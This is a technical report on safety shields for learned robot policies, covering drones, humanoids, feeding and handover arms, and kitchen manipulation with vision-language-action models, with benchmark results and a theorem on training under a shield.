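| Shield, correction penalty × 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Shield, correction penalty × 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Shield, correction penalty × 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

In the first row, adding a shield only after training lowers the return from 222 to 200 and makes the drone fly jerkily. The policy in the third row depends strongly on the shield. It has the highest return when shielded but is almost useless without the shield. Making the penalty ten times larger removes most of this dependence with little loss in performance. But even with the larger penalty, the policies broke the limits when the shield was off, so a good return without the shield doesn't mean that a policy is safe without it.

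The gain in performance is smaller than the first row suggests. The best shielded training raised the return by only 2 percent over policies trained without a shield but with a well-chosen penalty for breaking limits. On a physical drone, the gain was 20 percent over training without a penalty and 1.5 percent over training with one. The strongest reason to train with the shield is the result in the last column, especially if the robot has to learn in a real building.

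Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, draw the opposite conclusion about deployment. They train with a shield and a safety reward so that the policy itself learns the rule, then remove the shield. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. The researchers argue that humanoids have little computing time to spare and that noisy sensors make shields unreliable. The second reason is stronger, because their shield uses a simple formula that needs little computation. But removing the shield also removes the check on situations that training did not cover. For a robot among people, it seems better to train this way and keep the shield.

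### A theorem about training inside the shield

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (October 2025) that a perfect shield does not reduce performance in the long run. Engineers often assume that a shield reduces performance because it restricts what the policy can try.

The method starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states s, actions a, rewards r(s, a) and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′. Some states are failures, which the robot must avoid with certainty. Ω* is the largest safe set, and an action is safe in a state if every possible next state lies in Ω*.

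A perfect shield φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The filtered decision process is the world as the policy experiences it through the shield. It has the same states within Ω*, but the executed action determines what happens:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

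The theorem has three parts. First, the robot stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever learning method the engineer uses. Second, a method that is guaranteed to converge for ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges for the filtered one. Third, if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the policy and shield together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

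The best return in the filtered process equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because a safe policy proposes only safe actions, which a perfect shield leaves unchanged, so the policy earns the same return with or without the shield. It cannot be higher, because the robot executes only safe actions in the filtered process, so any policy combined with the shield is itself a safe policy.

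In the corridor example at the start of the report, a robot at speed 2 with a gap of 8 cells could keep its speed, because it needed only 6. A shield that added an unnecessary margin of 3 cells would force it to slow down. A policy trained with that shield could learn the best behaviour under the stricter rule, but it would never learn to use the safe space the shield ruled out. The theorem therefore does not apply to overcautious shields.

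The theorem also applies to the policy and shield together. A policy that proposes driving at full speed toward every wall can be optimal if the shield turns each proposal into the best safe action. In this sense, the policy's dependence on the shield is harmless, but only while the same shield stays in place.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car among fixed walls and pillars. One shield simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and approved the action if the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of two methods without a shield. A second shield, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with the two unshielded methods.

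### The conditions in a hospital corridor

The theorem requires a perfect shield, which a real service robot is unlikely to have. Oh and colleagues write that the exact method for computing the safe set does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. The positions and headings of a guide robot and its user already make six, and one passer-by adds at least two more. Designers therefore simplify the model and add margins, which shrink the safe set. The robot may remain safe, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much performance it loses.

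The shield and the world must also stay the same, but chairs move, floors get wet and the robot's brakes wear out. A designer can deal with moving chairs by including their positions in the state, but then the shield has to detect them reliably, because the theorem assumes that the shield has the correct state.

The third condition is that every training episode starts in the safe set. This is easy to ensure in simulation, where a program can choose the starting states, but harder in a hospital, where a nurse may switch the robot on while a patient is leaning against it.

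The 2023 guide robot met none of these conditions fully. Its shield looked only one step ahead, had blind spots and suppressed actions less strongly in training than in operation. The failed training at β = 0 therefore does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also guarantees convergence only for learning methods that already have a convergence guarantee without a shield, which usually requires enough exploration. Training a large neural network on camera images has no such guarantee.

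### FAITH: a learned shield on a humanoid

In *FAITH* (October 2026), Zhang, Singh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Amazon presented a shield for a robot far too complex for its safe set to be computed exactly. They trained the shield on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of an area representing a person.

One neural network estimates Q, the deepest intrusion into the protected area that will follow an action even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network is the shield. It learns to correct the proposed action so that this sum is as small as possible:

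(executed action − proposed action)² + λ × max(0, Q + δ)

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises actions that the first network predicts to be unsafe. Here δ is a safety margin, and a large λ gives safety priority. If no action is safe, the second term still favours the one with the least predicted harm. The shield can therefore still respond outside the safe set, which the theorem's perfect shield cannot do. The task policy trains through this shield and receives only the task reward.

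In 4,096 simulated walks, the robot with the learned shield stayed out of the protected area 99.95 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 percent without a shield, and kept 97 percent of the return. When the researchers pushed the robot, it stayed out 85.5 percent of the time, versus 21.5 percent without a shield. The best conventional shield reached 84.5 percent with a higher return. After a hard push, the robot with the learned shield gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

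Zhang and colleagues show that Oh and colleagues' theorem would apply if the robot's shield were perfect, but state that it is not a guarantee for the robot they built. The shield only approximates the safe set, λ is finite, and the networks make errors. A rate of 99.95 percent still means two failures in 4,096 walks. The measure of harm also does not account for how hard the robot hits someone. Trials on a physical robot, with boxes in place of a person, demonstrated the behaviour but produced no failure rates.

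### What to check after an update

If the safety proof covers every possible action, as it does for the perfect shield, it still holds when a manufacturer installs a new policy and leaves the shield unchanged. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers can then use one shield for any number of policies, provided that the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. The manufacturer still has to test whether the robot completes its tasks, how often the shield intervenes and whether the robot oscillates.

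A learned shield also needs new safety tests, because it learned from situations and actions that earlier policies produced. The results for FAITH are encouraging. When the researchers froze the shield and trained a new policy with it, a simulated driving robot stayed safe in every test and lost only about 4 percent of its return. When they added the shield only after training the policy, the return fell by more than half and the safety rate dropped to 98.4 percent.

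Changing the shield can be riskier than changing the policy. A stricter shield may block routes that the policy relies on, leaving the robot stuck. If an update removes a rule, the policy may start breaking that rule immediately, because it never learned to follow it without the shield. Before switching, engineers can run the new shield alongside the old one without letting it control the robot, and examine every case where the two disagree. They can then retrain the policy with the new shield, if retraining is possible.

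A change in the robot or its surroundings can invalidate both the shield and the policy, even if the software stays the same. A heavier load lengthens the braking distance, and a lidar in a new position has different blind spots. For a guide robot, a new user can have the same effect. When Kim, Kothari and colleagues used one set of values for all users instead of fitting the model to each person, the model's prediction error rose by 43 percent. Policies also received 21 to 28 percent less reward when the simulated user followed a different model than in training. So before a guide robot goes to a new owner, somebody should record how that person walks with it, refit the shield's prediction and test the policy again.

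## Feeding and handover: slowing a learned motion instead of redirecting it

Engineers trained the guide robot's policy together with its shield, but they cannot always do this. Many robot arms run policies trained on recordings of people steering the arm by remote control with no shield active. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for such policies called path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). When a person comes close, PACS slows or stops the arm without moving it off the policy's path.

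The researchers tested PACS on a Franka FR3, a research arm, in three tasks. In the first, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In the second, it took blocks from a moving hand. In the third, it put a forkful of food into a mouth and pulled the fork back out. A care robot might do the last two, but it would probably need a mobile base, which this arm lacks.

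### Why a push to the side makes a copied policy fail

For the tests on the physical arm, the policies learned each task from 50 demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs camera images and joint angles with the movement the human operator made next. Most of the policies were diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement like the demonstrated ones. The tests also included a small vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motions.

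A policy learned from demonstrations is reliable only near the positions the demonstrators passed through. Suppose they always lowered the gripper straight onto a red block. If a person's hand later reaches across, and a shield swings the gripper 15 cm to the left, the wrist camera shows the block from an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy still outputs a movement, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible one. A bad movement takes the arm further from the demonstrated positions, so the next one is likely to be worse.

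Roboticists call situations unlike the training data out of distribution. Here the shield creates such a situation. The person stays safe, but the robot no longer completes its task.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same effect and proposes collecting more varied demonstrations so that the policy can cope with a shield's corrections. This requires new recordings and training, whereas PACS works with an already trained policy if the policy has suitable inputs.

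### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a popular way to build a shield that redirects motion. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For an arm near a person's hand, h can be the distance between them minus a margin. In its simplest form, the shield allows a command only if it satisfies

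dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the hand, the arm may approach quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the distance may not shrink any further. If the arm always obeys the inequality, it stays in the safe set. If sensor noise or a modelling error puts it outside, the inequality drives it back.

Suppose α is 2 per second and h is 0.1 m, so the arm may approach a still hand at no more than 0.2 m/s. The policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the hand and 0.2 m/s to the right. The shield picks the closest allowed velocity, cutting the forward part to 0.2 m/s and leaving the sideways part unchanged. The arm then moves at 45° to the line towards the hand, instead of 22°. A shield that keeps to the path would scale both parts down, to 0.2 m/s forward and 0.08 m/s sideways. If the hand approaches at 0.3 m/s, the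 arm has to back away at 0.1 m/s.

Redirection can work well when the arm follows a planned path. *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey et al., 2022) used a barrier function on an arm that moves baskets in and out of deep fryers, often with only a few centimetres to spare. The baskets and fryers were not always in the positions used for the stored motions. The shield produced a collision-free motion in all 100 runs and took 223 milliseconds on average to adapt a whole movement, while planning a new one took almost 6 seconds. But this arm followed a stored list of waypoints, so after a detour it headed for the next one. A learned policy has no such list and works out its next movement from the latest camera image.

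Barrier functions can also cause problems without a learned policy. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that these functions can trap a system in an endless loop or stop it short of its goal. For example, an arm heading straight for a hand has no sideways motion to keep, so it may stop in front of the hand.

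### From a chunk of actions to a motion that can always stop

Most diffusion policies output several actions at once, called an action chunk. On the physical arm, a chunk from the diffusion policy contained 16 small joint movements, of which the arm carried out 6 before the policy produced a new chunk. At 33 milliseconds per movement, this gives about five chunks a second. PACS processes them as follows:

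1. A program adds up the movements to get a series of waypoints. It then computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the shield takes the next short piece of this trajectory and attaches a stopping motion along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during the combined motion, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time.
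4. If the combined motion obeys the safety rule, the arm executes the next piece. If not, the arm executes the last stopping motion that passed the check.

Earlier path-consistent shields accepted only a single goal position and brought the arm to rest there. Given a chunk of waypoints, such a shield has to stop the arm at every waypoint or skip some.

Steps 3 and 4 come from SARA shield, which Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) presented in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. SARA shield uses reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere a system could get to. It encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and assumes that the part may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. It also allows for measurement errors and delays.

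Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and can stop in 0.1 seconds. In that time a hand could cover 16 cm, and the arm covers another 2.5 cm while braking. The arm can therefore keep working until the hand is about 19 cm away, plus a margin for sensor errors.

We can prove that the arm stays safe. It starts at rest, which counts as safe. It executes a new piece of motion only if a checked stop follows that piece, so it always has a checked stop available. Once stopped, it can stay stopped. The shield therefore never runs out of allowed actions, and nobody has to solve a game covering all possible situations in advance.

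### Why the policy receives no speed reading

This approach works only if slowing down doesn't put the policy in an unfamiliar situation. If the gripper crosses the edge of the box at 0.4 m/s in every demonstration, a gripper standing still above the edge would be out of distribution for a policy that takes speed as an input, even though its position is familiar. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy on the physical arm only camera images and joint angles. A stopped arm then produces much the same inputs as a moving one at the same place, so the policy keeps proposing much the same movement until the person has gone.

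The simulated policy had only part of this protection, because it received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps and could in effect work out the speed from them. People also don't slow down along with the arm. If the arm waits for 3 seconds while a person clears away the green blocks, the cameras may show a combination of arm and table that no demonstration contains. Braking on the path therefore makes unfamiliar situations less likely but can't rule them out.

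### Contact as part of the task

An arm that must stop before any contact can't take a block from a person's hand. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), the simulator that Römer and colleagues later used, therefore offers a second mode, in which the arm slows to 5 mm per second before it touches a person. PACS can enforce either of the two ISO contact rules described for the serving robot. It can stop the arm before contact, or it can limit the contact force by limiting the arm's kinetic energy at the moment of contact.

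The limit depends on the body part and on whether the arm could clamp it, because a hand trapped against the table cannot give way as a free hand does when the gripper bumps into it. SARA shield treats clamping as possible if the person could be touching a fixed surface, the gap between arm and surface is no wider than the body part, and some part of the arm is moving towards the surface. The last column below converts the limits into speeds for an arm with an illustrative effective mass of 4 kg at the point of contact.

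| Task | Body part | Energy limit | Speed at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | hand | 0 J | stopped |
| Handover, clamping possible | hand | 0.014 J | 8 cm/s |
| Handover, hand free to move | hand | 0.265 J | 36 cm/s |
| Feeding | eye | 0.001 J | 2 cm/s |

Telling the two kinds of contact apart saves time. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing manual tasks in an arm's workspace and simulated how far the arm would get along its path with different shields. An arm that stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8 percent of the distance it would have covered without a shield. One that stopped at the last possible moment covered 59.2 percent. SARA shield, which also allows harmless contact, reached 92.6 percent, but only 82.3 percent if it treated every contact as clamping. In collision tests with a physical arm, no measurement exceeded its limit.

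### What the simulation shows

Römer and colleagues used three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added a ball that moved across the table in fixed patterns to stand in for a person. The policies had learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The results table gives success rates over 100 runs. "Stop" means the arm had to stop before contact, and "energy" means it could touch the ball gently.

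| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected controller | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS switched off ("OFF") | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| One action at a time, stop | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| One action at a time, energy | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, stop | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, energy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

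The success rate is about 20 points lower with PACS than with the unprotected controller, but the shield is not the cause. In the "OFF" row, the program computes the same trajectory as PACS but never executes a stopping motion, and the average success rate is already down to 0.70. Switching the shield on changes the average by −0.01 or +0.02, which is well within chance for 100 runs.

The loss therefore occurs between the policy's output and the arm's motion. The unprotected controller moves the gripper directly to the positions the policy requests, while the other methods first convert these positions into joint angles. Römer and colleagues consider small errors in this conversion the most likely reason for the drop on the nut task, where a slight misalignment is enough to miss the peg. The comparison can't separate the effect of the conversion from that of the trajectory calculation, because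 "OFF" includes both. The unprotected controller also carried out eight actions per chunk instead of two. On the physical arm, the policy outputs joint movements directly, so the conversion to joint angles isn't needed.

The paper reports an improvement of "up to 68%" over barrier functions. This means 68 percentage points, the difference between success rates of 0.72 and 0.04, so PACS succeeded 18 times as often. The 28 percent gain from using whole chunks is also in percentage points.

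The average of 0.04 probably understates how well barrier functions can work. *VLPSA* (2026) also addresses the problem that correcting each action separately lets the arm drift from the policy's plan. Like PACS, it turns the whole chunk into a trajectory, but it follows that trajectory with a barrier function. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) uses a barrier function for vehicles that leaves the steering as planned and changes only the acceleration. A barrier function can therefore also brake along a planned path, and what matters for a copied policy is whether the shield may change that path.

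Reachability checks can still conflict with the policy. *RAIL* (2024) combined such a check with policies learned from demonstrations and recorded no collisions. Success rates rose in some cases, but tasks could take longer because the shield and the policy conflicted.

### Results on the physical arm

Each row of the next table covers 30 runs with the shield off and 30 with it on. The figures come from Römer and colleagues, who tested SmolVLA, the small vision-language-action model, only on the handover because it struggled with the other two tasks.

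| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in violation without PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The arm violated its safety rule in every run without PACS and in none with it. The rule is broken as soon as a contact above the energy limit is possible, given everywhere the person could move, so a violation doesn't mean that the arm hit somebody. Still, the policies clearly had not learned from the demonstrations alone to keep a safe speed near people.

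Success rates with and without PACS differ by at most one run in 30. That is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to confirm the researchers' claim that success stays within 5 points of the unprotected policy. PACS also doesn't improve a weak policy. The feeding policy failed in 11 of 30 runs with or without it.

In the sorting task, the researchers also tested a barrier function. It succeeded in 43 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for PACS, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The recorded paths support the explanation. PACS kept the gripper within the region that the demonstrations covered, while the barrier function often pushed it out, and the policy then had difficulty returning. Successful runs also took longer with the barrier function, averaging 35.8 seconds compared with 32.6 for PACS.

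PACS was also fast enough for these tasks. A safety check took 0.2 milliseconds on average, and computing a new trajectory took about 5 milliseconds. In a version of the sorting task without a person, the computed trajectories shortened the average run from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds.

The feeding results provide little evidence about real meals. The 30 runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth instead of a person. The researchers then tried the task with a real person. The arm slowed down on its approach and moved the fork in and out carefully, but they give no success rate for this trial.

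### When the person needs the arm to move away

If someone rests a forearm on the table in the robot arm's path, PACS stops the arm until the person moves. It cannot steer around a stationary obstacle, a problem Römer and colleagues leave to future work. A barrier function might guide the arm past the forearm, but it could disrupt the policy. For a service robot, it would make sense to brake first and, if the path stays blocked for several seconds, ask the person to move or have a planner find another route.

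The energy rule has a more serious weakness in feeding. If a man starts to cough with the fork just in front of his lips, the rule still lets the arm move toward him at a speed that would not injure him. Stopping would be better, but he needs the robot to move the fork away. Someone with good control of their head and neck can lean back, but many people who need help with eating cannot.

The robot could also retract its arm along the path it has just travelled. These positions are part of the policy's learned motion, and they were unobstructed a moment ago. The shield would still have to check the retreat like any other motion, because a carer may have reached in behind the fork. The retreat would also need a trigger, such as a button, a spoken word or a camera that recognises coughing.

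A similar problem arises if the arm pins a hand against the table. SARA shield limits the force of the impact but leaves the lasting pressure to a separate reaction system. In their tests, Thumm and colleagues used a force sensor on the gripper that responded within a tenth of a second. Without such a system, an arm that only stops could keep the hand trapped, like the arm at the kitchen counter described earlier.

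Slowing down also doesn't correct a wrong path. If the policy steers the fork towards the eye instead of the mouth, PACS only limits the energy of the contact. A stricter shield may leave the robot unable to do its job. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm spills the contents of a bag when lifting it. One shield prevented the spill only by keeping the arm from lifting the bag.

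The guarantee also depends on assumptions that suit workbench tasks better than feeding. Thumm and colleagues assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, yet people lean towards a fork to eat from it. The feeding limit applies to a head that can move freely, but the same contact would clamp a wheelchair user's head against a headrest. The shield also needs the person's position. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which few homes have, though they note that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it.

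### Robots that cannot stop at once

An arm on a fixed base can stop within a fraction of a second, and its motors can hold it still at any point on its path. A wheeled base needs far more room to stop; the calculated distance for the serving robot at 1 m/s is 1.77 m. For feeding, the simplest solution is to park the base first and move only the arm while the fork is near the person.

Walking robots pose a harder problem because, like the kicking humanoid in Urumqi, they may fall if they halt on one foot. Taking the step more slowly doesn't help, because slowing the motors doesn't slow the fall. Thumm and colleagues plan to extend their method to mobile arms and humanoids. For a humanoid, the backup motion would have to end in a stable stance instead of an immediate stop. Reaching that stance may take an extra step off the planned path, and the shield would also have to check the space for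 that step for people.

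## Household manipulation: deciding which contacts are forbidden

The feeding arm needed a rule about contact with one person, but a kitchen robot touches things all the time. To fetch a cup, it must grip the cup, lift it off one surface and set it down on another. A shield that kept the gripper 5 cm from everything would block the grasp. If the engineer exempted only the cup, the robot could pick it up but never put it down, because the table would still count as an obstacle.

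The engineer therefore has to permit the contacts a task needs and forbid the rest, and which contacts are permitted changes with every request. If somebody asks for the cup, the wine glass beside it is an obstacle, but a request for the glass reverses their roles.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works out this division from the instruction and the camera images. It puts a shield around a vision-language-action model (VLA) without changing the model. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on the same model of fixed arm as in the feeding tests, so the results don't cover a robot that also drives around the kitchen.

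### From the instruction to a safe start

The VLA outputs a short sequence of arm movements. Before the arm executes them, the system goes through these steps:

1. A vision-language model names the target and the destination in the instruction. For "put the carrot in the bowl", these are the carrot and the bowl.
2. A segmentation program marks the pixels that belong to these objects. A depth camera gives the distance to each pixel, which turns the marked areas into points in space. The shield removes the robot's own points and finds the patch of surface under the target.
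3. The shield builds two sets of obstacles, one for the gripper and one for the object it carries. From each set it leaves out whatever that body has to touch, such as the target, the surface under it or the destination. Every other point is an obstacle, even if the program could not assign it to any object.
4. It predicts where the gripper and the carried object will be after each of the next five movements.
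5. It releases only the movements before the first one that brings either body within 6.67 cm of an obstacle in its set.
6. If the very first movement comes too close, the arm retreats briefly, upwards and away from the nearest obstacle. The shield then checks again with new images.

The shield needs two sets of forbidden contacts, one for an empty gripper and one for a gripper holding an object, because a carried object changes the robot's shape. A frying pan extends far beyond the gripper's fingers, and it may be allowed to touch the stove even though the gripper perhaps should not. The shield infers from the gripper's width and last command whether the gripper is holding something.

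The prediction in step 4 is necessary because the arm lags behind its commands. Wang and colleagues model the gripper as if a damped spring pulled it towards the commanded position:

acceleration = ω² × (commanded position − position) − 2ω × velocity

Here ω is about 12.25 per second. A gripper that starts from rest covers about 13 percent of the commanded distance in the first 0.05-second control step, and its momentum carries over into the next step. A shield that added up the commands would therefore check the wrong positions.

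Suppose the predicted distances to the nearest obstacle are 12, 10, 8, 6 and 5 cm. The fourth is below 6.67 cm, so the arm executes only the first three movements. The VLA then generates a new sequence from the latest images.

The 6.67 cm threshold is the sum of a 1.51 cm margin and the largest distance the gripper moves in five steps. That is a large clearance for a kitchen. If a cup stands 4 cm from a glass, the gripper can hardly reach the cup without coming within 6.67 cm of the glass, so the shield would probably refuse every attempt to grasp it.

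The retreat is the fallback action, but Wang and colleagues do not describe any check that the retreat itself is safe. An arm retreating upwards could hit a wall cupboard above it. The retreat also takes the arm off the policy's path, which risks the out-of-distribution behaviour described for the feeding arm.

### Fewer violations, but hardly more finished tasks

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the benchmark for the simulated tests. Half of the 900 episodes involve obstacles on a table, and half involve simulated human hands holding objects in the arm's way. Each half has three levels: still obstacles, moving obstacles, and objects or hand postures absent from the training data.

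The VLA was π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. The original version broke a safety rule in 71.1 percent of episodes. Cui and colleagues had also trained a safer version on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which a motion planner generated and people screened, but it still broke a rule in 52.6 percent of episodes. Adding the shield to this version reduced the figure to 6.1 percent, while an earlier shield based on a control barrier function reduced it only to 37.7 percent.

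Wang and colleagues also report violation-free task success (VF), the percentage of episodes in which the robot finishes the task without breaking any rule. For the safety-trained model, the shield raised VF only from 25.3 to 25.6 percent.

| Model | Broke a rule | Finished without a violation (VF) | No violation, but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 640 | 60 | 200 |
| Original with shield | 204 | 131 | 565 |
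| Safety-trained | 473 | 228 | 199 |
| Safety-trained with shield | 55 | 230 | 615 |

With the safety-trained model, the shield prevented 418 violations but added only two clean successes. Almost all the prevented violations became episodes in which the robot did no harm but did not finish the task. The shield can stop a bad movement, but it doesn't plan a way around the obstacle. The VLA gets no information about why its movements stopped, so it may well propose much the same movement again.

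Leaving a task unfinished is better than breaking a glass or injuring someone's hand, but a robot that finishes only one task in four will not stay in use for long. Wang and colleagues leave a better balance between protection and task completion to future work.

The shield's advantage over safety training is clearest with unfamiliar hand postures, where the safety-trained model broke a rule in 80.7 percent of episodes and the shield cut this to 3.3 percent. The shield measures the distance to an unfamiliar object the same way it does to a familiar one. The earlier barrier-function shield finished more of these episodes cleanly, 29.3 percent compared with 16 percent, but it allowed violations in 54 percent, a tradeoff few people would accept with someone's hand in the scene.

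On the physical arm, the VLA had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When the researchers added an obstacle, it completed none of 20 trials without contact, but with the shield it completed all 20. The shield evidently left enough room for this task, which it did not do for most of the simulated tasks. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent.

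### Guarding the forearm and following a moving object

CarryOn's shield checks the gripper and the carried object, so the forearm could still sweep a jug off the table. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) covers more of the arm by enclosing the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids. The ellipsoids don't cover the elbow, the upper arm or any carried object.

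This shield lets the arm touch everything except one hazard, such as a bottle in its path, which a vision-language model identifies. A detector and a depth camera place an ellipsoid around the hazard, and a control barrier function keeps the arm's five ellipsoids away from it. CarryOn, by contrast, forbids contact with everything except the objects that the task needs.

To follow a moving hazard, the program tracks points on it from one image to the next and shifts the ellipsoid every quarter of a second. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds, whereas detecting the object again would take about 460.

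Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the shield with the original π0.5 model in simulated scenes where the hazard stood still or moved in one of five patterns. They counted any displacement of the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision. By this measure, the arm collided with the hazard in 65.6 percent of episodes without the shield and 27.3 percent with it. The share of tasks finished without a collision rose from 29.4 to 50.4 percent with the shield. When only recorded contacts between robot and hazard are counted, the collision rate was 53.9 percent without the shield and 13.2 percent with it. Forbidding contact with a single object probably leaves the arm more room to work than CarryOn's rule does, but the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

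The additional ellipsoids account for part of the improvement. In tests with a stationary hazard, collisions occurred in 31.3 percent of episodes when the shield guarded only the gripper and in 25.2 percent when it also guarded the wrist and forearm. The shield also had a drawback similar to CarryOn's. The share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5 percent without a shield to 21.9 percent with full coverage.

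When a person carried the hazard across the path of a small physical arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The arm finished the task in 11 trials with the shield and 13 without it.

The simulated hazards moved at 5 cm per second, about as fast as someone slides a bowl across a table. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed for the feeding arm, would travel 40 cm between two updates. This shield therefore suits objects that people push or carry slowly, rather than a child reaching for a biscuit.

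The program's fallback is also weak. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the program executes the policy's original command and records the event. Because this allows a command that a shield should block, Agarwal and Raghunathan present the reduction in collisions as a measured result without a guarantee. Braking would usually be safer, though it would not help if the hazard were moving towards the arm.

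*VLPSA* extends protection to the whole arm and to the object in the gripper. Once the gripper closes, the program adds points on the surface of a volume enclosing the object and checks them like points on the arm. In simulation, this raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. The method still has to handle necessary contact. For example, a cup on a table already touches the table when the gripper closes, so it starts outside the safe set, and the barrier function has to guide it into the safe set.

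### Rules about what the gripper touched earlier

Suppose a robot puts raw chicken in a pan and then picks up a bread roll. Neither movement comes near an obstacle, and the task requires both contacts. The second is harmful only because of the first, so no distance measured at that moment could reveal the problem. The rule has to refer to the past:

`G (raw_contact → (¬clean_contact W cleaned))`

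After touching raw food, the gripper must not touch anything clean until it has been cleaned. W stands for "weak until", the operator used in the safety chip's book example. With this operator, the robot doesn't have to clean its gripper if it touches nothing clean afterwards.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents ten rule templates of this kind. Others let the robot reach into a drawer only when the drawer is fully open, or release an object only once it is completely inside the cabinet. The rules refer to properties such as "raw" and "fragile" instead of particular objects, so one rule covers both chicken and fish. Contamination also spreads in the model, for instance from meat to a cutting board and then to a plate.

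Current policies often break these rules. In a simulator for kitchen tasks, Huang and colleagues ran five robot policies 2,500 times each, and each policy broke at least one rule in 29 to 42 percent of its runs. The average violation rate was 12 percent on single-skill tasks and 60 percent on the longest ones. On simpler tabletop tasks, seven policies broke rules in 3 to 27 percent of runs. Many of the runs that broke a rule still reached the goal, so an engineer who looked only at success rates would miss the violations.

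These figures seem accurate. When the researchers ran the same program on recordings of human operators, a human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it reported. But the hygiene results are weak evidence about the policies, because the simulator has no cleaning skill and many tasks begin with raw food already on boards and plates. Once the gripper is contaminated, it breaks the rule whenever it touches something clean for more than a second. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute these violations to the benchmark.

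SafeManip monitors recorded runs and never changes an action. It also uses exact object positions and contact lists from the simulator. A robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate these from its sensors.

A shield could enforce some of the rules. For the hygiene rule, it would have to track whether the gripper is contaminated and, if so, block contact with the bread roll until the robot has washed the gripper. The rule is realizable because the robot can always stand still. But a robot without a cleaning routine could never make a sandwich after handling chicken, so the engineer has to supply the routine along with the rule. Rules such as "Hold the bottle steadily until you release it" are harder to enforce because the bottle can slip, and slipping is not an action that a shield can block.

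Adding the rules to the model's instructions was no substitute for enforcing them at runtime. In an exploratory test, a long safety prompt cut one policy's success rate from 43.9 to 6.9 percent but reduced its violation rate by less than a tenth.

### Learning what a spill looks like

An engineer can define a collision as a distance of zero, but it is much harder to write a formula for sweets about to fall out of an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) have the robot learn the hazard from images. The resulting latent safety filter works with the latent state z, a neural network's compressed description of the camera images.

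The filter has three learned parts. A world model predicts the next latent state z′ after an action. A classifier ℓ gives a negative number if the state shows a spill. A third network estimates whether the robot can still prevent one:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach )

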